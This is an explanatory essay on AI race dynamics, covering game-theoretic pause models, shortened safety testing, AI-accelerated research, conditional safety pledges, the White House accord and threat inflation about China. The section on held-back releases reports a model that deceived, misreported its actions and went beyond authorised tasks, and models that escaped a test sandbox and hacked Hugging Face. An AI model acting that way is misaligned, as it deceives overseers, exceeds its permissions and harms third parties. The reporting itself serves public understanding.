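| Both race | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.13 | −1.08 |
| Stable outcome | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

In the starting case, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the two firms faced in the patent race. A state that trusts its rival to pause will also pause if the loser gets 30 percent of what the winner gets, or if it believes the risk is higher. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good, each state will pause even if it expects the other to race.

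The last column contradicts Tan's result because here one state can reduce the danger by pausing alone. When both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one pauses, it still wins 18 percent of the time, with a safe system, so the chance falls to about 12 percent. That small reduction matters a great deal if a catastrophe is bad enough. In Tan's model, pausing alone does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so no value of D can make up for losing the prize.

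For equal states with W at 1, racing is the only stable outcome when C is below about 1.6, and pausing is the only stable outcome when C is above about 8.9. Between those limits, the result depends on trust. With W at 0.7, the limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Both states have to believe that the cost of a catastrophe is above the limit, but they don't have to agree on what it is.

A large gap between the states creates another problem. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 95 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader pauses if C is above zero. Its rival still races unless C is above about 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion.

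Their model may make a moratorium look better than it is. In the model, if both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe. A pause that only delayed the danger would be worth less. The states also choose only once, and the loser never builds a system of its own.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would move the world towards the right of the table. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including the first global AI safety summit and the creation of national safety institutes. The American government's later talk of winning the race suggests the opposite. Public opinion is clearer, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said that AI was advancing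 too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. But Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the table's starting case, states accept a 15 percent risk.

The winner's advantage may be easier to change than beliefs about catastrophe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers and conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. In Roussel and colleagues' game, a smaller advantage makes a mutual pause possible, but racing also remains stable until the advantage shrinks much further. With C at 1, W would have to fall to about 0.2 before two equal states would each pause whatever the other did.

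### Seeing a rival slow down

A state or company that could watch its rival would not have to rely on trust alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether two firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them to.

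In the model, each firm can change its speed at any time, and safety research advances steadily at a fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's technology is beyond what safety research can handle. It would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α as its own technology improves and shrink at a rate of β as its rival's improves.

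Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 per unit of time. When the hazard from racing is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the danger to both firms, and no lasting agreement to pace is possible. If only one firm races, the pacing firm gives up (1 − g)α = 1 in growth. When the hazard is above 1, a firm would rather spend some time in safety than race continuously, even if its rival never slows down.

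When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the firms may end up racing or pacing. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

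Greater danger makes firms more cautious here, the opposite of what Tan finds, because pacing together removes the danger entirely and each firm can see whether the other is pacing. Faster safety research also favours pacing, since it narrows the gap between a safe speed and top speed, but it does not guarantee that firms will pace. If the hazard rises in proportion to how far the firms are ahead of safety research, racing can remain stable even when that research advances almost as fast as the firms could.

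Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Labs use their best models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about a breakthrough only months later. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by adding a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. A firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead during the delay, and it keeps that lead after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

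One unit of time here is the period in which a firm at top speed could multiply its profits by about seven if its rival stood still. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and Fudenberg and Koh's discount rate of 3, the firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about 0.6 units. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is less than 0.1 units. The firms can therefore tolerate much less secrecy when the danger is moderate than when it is large. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR, a group that tests AI models, follow their internal work.

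At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, gives a reason for this difficulty. It looks at firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop before the danger passes a certain level. If that news takes long enough to arrive, both may race until a disaster happens, because the first to stop would be behind for too long before its rival followed.

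Competition for profits also affects how far the firms go before they stop. In one example, they stop at a hazard of 0.3 if they always split the market evenly, but at 0.8 if the more advanced firm gets a larger share.

Faster news can even make matters worse, up to a point. Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped. Suppose each is fairly confident, but not sure, that the other is willing to stop at all. When news is slow, waiting for confirmation is dangerous, and both may stop at once. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so both wait and neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe enough to be worthwhile only when news is faster still. If the firms trust each other very little to begin with, they race until a disaster happens.

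## How developers shorten their schedules

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm either races or paces itself. A real developer has several ways to reach a capability sooner, and each affects different people. Skipping a month of tests puts users and the public at risk, while diverting computers from a chatbot annoys its customers and costs the company money.

### Less time for testing

A developer usually finishes training a model weeks or months before releasing it. During that time, its staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, and for ways around the model's safeguards. Shortening this period costs almost no money and gets the product to customers sooner, but the developer may miss faults that take time to appear.

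The best-documented cases come from OpenAI. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had only days with the company's 2025 models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) reported that the company compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners, and in 2025 it attributed the shorter tests partly to automation.

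Automation can make a short test as good as a long one. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who hunt for jailbreaks in return for rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met this goal in October, almost three months early. But the goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, where testers already know what to look for. Automated tests are less likely to catch a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

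### Computing power from safety or customers

A developer can also speed up capability research by giving it computing power that was going to safety work or to customers. In Gan's example, labs racing at full speed put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and 45 percent into serving customers. Abolishing safety research would increase the computing power for capability research by only 10 percent, while moving all the power that serves customers would increase it by 90 percent.

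Developers that divert computing power from customers to research lose income that helps pay for their next data centre. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. Research was already taking most of the computing power, and cutting off customers would have hurt the company's income and its appeal to investors.

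Safety teams are easier to cut because they bring in no revenue. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. The team never received it, according to Fortune's sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024). Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

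More recently, OpenAI has moved some computing power toward safety work. In August 2026 it expanded its monitoring of how its models use tools, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also promised more computing power for understanding how its systems reason.

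Trailing developers can save computing power by distilling a leading developer's model, which seems to narrow the gap without closing it. But they then depend on a product that the leading developer can restrict.

### AI that helps to build its successor

The largest gains now seem to come from using AI for AI research. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

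Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many capability tests. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

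METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic's pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

The index may exaggerate the speed-up. It covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may improve fastest on those. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. However, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

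Anthropic's own staff gave much higher numbers. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who used to spend half of each week writing code and now writes it 12 times as fast would finish the same work in 54 percent of the time, and so get about 1.8 times as much done. A reply to a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes the general point that if the other half of the work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can only double the total.

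METR had objected to Anthropic's use of surveys before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also left out the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI could do all of it. By November, METR thought roughly this had happened, with researchers still directing the work and using AI mostly as an assistant.

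The speed-up also matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration." Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed.

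Faster research leaves less time to understand each model before the next one arrives. Anthropic's August risk report described the company as of July 15, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and another model finished training in August or September. Pausing also means giving up more progress. If the pace of progress has doubled, a company that stops for three months of safety work gives up as much as it used to achieve in six. Faster research can also help safety work, as Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks shows. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and warns that monitoring and safety may not keep up.

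Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

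Then, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both accounts could be true if most of the help came after the October measurements, or if AI helped a great deal without raising the index faster than before. A company also has reasons to stress its speed to investors and its steadiness to people worried about safety. No outside group has examined Google DeepMind's data as METR examined Anthropic's, so METR's estimate deserves more weight than either of Google DeepMind's statements, though it applies only to Anthropic.

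### Why a developer might hide how fast it is going

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

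Suppose a lab found that letting AI agents run small experiments overnight halved the time between having an idea and learning whether it worked. A rival that read about the finding would know where to assign its engineers and could skip the approaches that had failed. Even the result alone, without the details, would help the rival, as the release of o1 helped OpenAI's competitors.

Disclosure can also speed up a race by frightening rivals. A company that hears that the leader's AI is accelerating its own development may decide that it has to catch up this year or never, and cut its testing to do so. The American response to Sputnik is a precedent. A company that is far enough behind, however, might give up.

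Anthropic's compromise is to publish the speed while withholding the method. The published figure may still alarm rivals, and outsiders have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check its evidence. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought they were right on balance. The redactions also protect Anthropic's business, so his safety argument is hard to separate from ordinary commercial secrecy. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report. If officials kept it confidential, they could judge the danger without showing rivals how to go faster.

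Keeping the speed secret has a drawback, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model an agreement to slow down is harder to sustain when rivals take a long time to find out. OpenAI has recently been more open about its speed. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), the company said it would publish a sensitive measure of its models' progress over time because the industry needed a shared yardstick.

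### Promises that lapse if a rival moves first

Several developers have published policies on the safeguards they will have in place before building or releasing dangerous models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, no longer has this commitment, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. Under this version, Anthropic will not stop developing a model it classes as dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

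OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses, though the details differ quite a lot. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

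| Policy | Version | What a rival would have to do | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Hold back from adopting its own |
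| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Relax its requirements, after confirming that the risk has changed and saying so publicly, but stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | February 2026 | Release a comparable or better model | Keep developing a model that it classes as dangerous |

Anthropic's promise was therefore already conditional in 2024, but the condition then was that a rival had been careless. Under the 2026 version, a rival only has to be level or ahead. OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions of the four, but it may not last, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the framework dates to 2023.

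Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Gan's model partly supports this, since a lab that slows down alone ends up much worse off. But in the same model, slowing down alone still lowers the chance of catastrophe.

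The strength of the argument depends on the danger. If a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second model of the same ability adds little danger. Loss of control is different because each system adds its own risk, however careless a rival has been. If two systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be almost 10 percent.

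Conditional promises also become more likely to lapse as the number of competitors grows. Suppose each rival independently has a 20 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model during the year. A promise that lapses if any rival does so has a 20 percent chance of lapsing with one rival and a 59 percent chance with four. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits how far its safeguards can fall. But if every company followed the same rule, their safeguards could still fall to just above those of the least careful developer.

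In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on, which will make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other, though he credits the company for announcing the change openly. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new policy at Anthropic, thinks the mistake was making such specific commitments. A company that cannot keep a promise may do less harm by withdrawing it than by quietly ignoring it. But Mowshowitz's point about trust is strong, because a promise can slow rivals only if they believe it, and they now have good reason to expect that the next one will also be dropped under competitive pressure.

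### Releases that developers held back

Racing developers sometimes choose to wait. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report its actions accurately, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

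Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI still withheld it, at least for a while, because of how it behaved. The improvement and the behavior may be connected. Users want an agent that keeps working through obstacles, but an agent that pushes too hard may use a tool nobody has allowed it to use.

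This is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that a company would make a large sacrifice for safety. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. The delay was also short. By mid-November Epoch AI was comparing the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its rivals.

OpenAI's earlier pauses probably set it back more. During a cybersecurity test, its models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that a coming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. In August it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run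 on hold for longer. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, said teams would have to wait as long as the new safeguards took.

In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says that the company's stricter requirements slow its releases. These are OpenAI's accounts of its own conduct, but the dates of the pauses and the missed October launch support them. The pauses followed accidents that had publicly embarrassed the company, so they do not show that it would have paused otherwise.

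The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models, before any release, so longer testing before a release does not remove all of the danger and can add to it if the test environment is not secure. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security could catch up. This costs Anthropic sales and gives rivals less to distil. But a pause in releases does not by itself stop staff from using unreleased models, and according to METR, such models were responsible for much of the speedup in Anthropic's research.

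### The White House accord

The day after OpenAI shelved its model, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five came from companies that develop AI models: Elon Musk (xAI), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Sundar Pichai (Google). The sixth, Jensen Huang, runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

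The accord is one page long and has four layers of controls, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes in detail.

| Layer | What each company agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
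| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the process and receive the reports |

The first layer covers training as well as release, which matters because the break-in at Hugging Face happened before release. Using an outside auditor is also better than having companies judge only themselves. But the accord has no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and rivals would not automatically learn the results. OpenAI complained two months later that it was still making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

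The accord does not limit how fast a company can develop AI, and it sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan expects no slowdown from the accord, though audits that found serious faults could delay a model while the company fixed them. A company under pressure would still decide for itself when a fault was fixed.

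Two of the companies that signed have since asked for more. In November, Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely continuations. Companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text to compare models fairly.

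In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal limits, including audits, evaluators who work inside each company, and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. He still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. A legal limit would bind a company whatever its rivals did, so it would not lapse as the companies' own promises can. But it would need the support of a government whose president, like Huang, has rejected calls to slow down.

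## Claims about a rival's lead

Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, argue it would make the United States lose ground to its rivals. Whether the critics are right depends on what the rivals are doing, which outsiders know only in part. This makes threat inflation possible, where someone overstates a rival's progress or intentions, knowingly or not.

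### How a false alarm can come true

Suppose a satellite photographs a rival's new factory, which could make anywhere from 20 to 200 missiles a year. A company that sells missiles to its own government has a reason to stress the higher figure, and so does a politician who wants to call the government weak. The public hears only the higher figure, and parliament orders 500 missiles to be safe. The rival had planned to build 20 a year, but it sees the order and builds 200, so the people who raised the alarm now seem to have been right.

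None of this requires anyone to lie, and the same thing can happen in a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe. Suppose two states each get 10 if both hold back and 4 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 4 + 2p for building, so a state holds back when p is above one half.

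If each state puts p at 0.7, both hold back. If a campaign in one state then lowers that state's estimate to 0.4, building is worth 4.8 to it and holding back only 4, so it builds. The other state sees this and builds too, and each ends up with 4 instead of 10. The first state's fear was mistaken when it started building, but anyone who looks later will find its rival building as fast as it can.

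### Bombers and missiles that did not exist

At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, American observers counted 28 of the Soviet Union's new Bison heavy bombers. By the usual account there were only 18, and ten were counted twice because they flew past, circled round out of sight and returned with eight more. With little other evidence, analysts estimated production from the size of the factory and assumed that the Soviets wanted as many long-range bombers as they could make. By 1956, American estimates of the Soviet heavy bomber force in about 1960 ran as high as 800.

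Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, held hearings on this "bomber gap" in 1956. Air Force generals testified that the Soviets were pulling ahead, and Congress gave the Air Force over $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. That July, the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began photographing the Soviet Union. Its photographs showed no Bison bombers at nine long-range bomber bases. The Soviet Union had well under 200 heavy bombers in 1960, while the United States had built 744 B-52s by 1962.

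The missile gap followed almost at once. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. A committee advising Eisenhower warned that American bombers might soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack, and its report leaked to the newspapers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In the summer of 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop forecast that the Soviets would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles in 1961 and the Americans 70. Senator John F. Kennedy drew on Alsop's warnings in a Senate speech that August and campaigned on the gap when he ran for president in 1960.

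The table gives successive figures for the Soviet force of 1961.

| Date | Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1958 | Joseph Alsop | 1,000 |
| August 1958 | US intelligence agencies | Perhaps 500, or by 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | US intelligence agencies | 140 to 200 by the middle of the year |
| June 1961 | US intelligence agencies | 50 to 100 |
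| September 1961 | US intelligence agencies, with new satellite photographs | 10 to 25 |
| Later evidence | Soviet records | About 4 ready for use |

U-2 flights had found no large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the Air Force argued that the missiles were in the rest. The flights stopped after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. In August an American satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, and the White House played down the remark. In October the government announced that the United States was well ahead.

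By then Kennedy had already sped up the American missile programmes. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on 41 submarines, although some of Kennedy's advisers thought far fewer would be enough. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the Soviet Union's shortage of long-range ones. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The false alarm of the 1950s was only one cause of this build-up, along with the humiliation over Cuba and the ambitions of the Soviet armed forces.

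Some of the American error was honest. The intelligence agencies lowered their forecasts as they got better photographs, as careful analysts should. Eisenhower doubted the gap but could not say why without revealing the U-2 flights, so the public debated it with worse information than the government had.

But the errors also matched budget interests more closely than honest mistakes would have. The Air Force, which would get most of the new bombers and missiles, usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave lower ones. Symington got some of his missile figures from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, the maker of America's Atlas missile. Lanphier may well have believed the figures, and Kennedy may have believed in the gap too, though claiming it existed helped him win an election.

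### Who says there is a race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that something similar is happening with AI. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He writes, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the race story. He says the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Many of those who warn about China stand to gain from investment or looser rules.

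In April 2026 he published a longer study, *When the Chips Are Down*, with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They traced how technology companies and investors had invoked the race since 2017 and which policies they had used it to argue for. Liu tells much of this history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on advertisements, testimony to Congress and companies' submissions to the government. The table lists some cases.

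| Year | Who made the claim | Claim about China | Policy the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | American companies would fall behind Chinese ones | Fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2023 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | It was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | Faster military use of AI |
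| 2024 | A website paid for by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | A California bill would let it "take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI | More than 30 mentions in one submission | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

Altman's claim most resembles the missile gap. An American official who looked into it concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Some of the other speakers also benefited commercially, such as Scale AI, which won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. But these contracts do not prove that the warnings were insincere or caused the spending, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI.

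Companies and officials have used the same race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tighter controls on selling chips to China so that it cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Under President Biden, officials increasingly thought of winning as reaching AGI before China. David Sacks, until recently President Trump's AI adviser, defined it as having the world run on American technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found warnings about Chinese or global competition in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's submissions for the government's AI Action Plan.

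The study shows who used the argument and for what purpose, but it cannot show how American policy would have turned out without it. Liu accepts that some of the people she describes have sincere and legitimate worries. She also discloses a possible bias, since Transformer's main funder gave money to two of the think tanks that helped shape Biden's chip controls.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China is not racing, American companies are still racing each other. In Gan's model, three labs race at full speed without any foreign rival. The claim that China is racing weakens the case for a common rule. If China is not racing, an American law could bind every company at the frontier as long as they are all American, but the same law might only give China the lead if China is close behind and determined to win.

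### How China has reacted

The chip controls Biden introduced in October 2022 made AI development in China slower and more expensive. Chinese developers adapted by using chips the rules still allowed, better software and models that needed less computing power, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The controls were meant to keep China behind, but they probably pushed Chinese companies towards the efficiency that alarmed Washington after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The release came on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI safety. Sacks said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

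Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls corner China and lead it to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. American language may matter too. When the AI Action Plan came out, the researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant told her that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it fits the pattern of the arms race, in which hardliners on each side help those on the other.

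### Paying influencers to warn about China

In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that the group Build American AI was paying social media influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's. She found out because a marketing agency, SM4, invited her to take part. Agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video.

The campaign began with lifestyle influencers saying that AI helped them in their daily lives and that America should lead in it. Uche Madson, who makes videos about motherhood, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. The second phase was about China. In a sample script, a parent worried that China might get their children's data and take American jobs, and ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* says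 that some influencers refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to slip politics into lifestyle videos.

Several influencers labelled their posts as advertisements without saying who had paid. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* later found that one of them, Melissa Strahle, had a new line in her post saying she was proud to work with Build American AI. A briefing document included a request for more "left-leaning" influencers, including political commentators. But a Republican operative answered WIRED's questions for Build American AI, according to *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies.

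Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a political fund that also spends heavily on elections. The fund says that leaders of OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity support it. OpenAI and Palantir told WIRED that they had not funded either group. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given the fund $25 million, which OpenAI describes as a personal donation. But the newsletter Obsolete reported that in June the head of Build American AI, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter. OpenAI again denied being a funder.

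The campaign is good evidence that people close to the industry paid to spread alarm and that viewers often could not tell it was paid for. It is weak evidence about whether the alarm was justified, since many officials who took no money also believe that China is trying hard to win. The total cost and the effect on viewers are unknown. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) presented the campaign as proof that the United States hypes a Chinese threat, so it gave Chinese state media an easy reason to dismiss American warnings.

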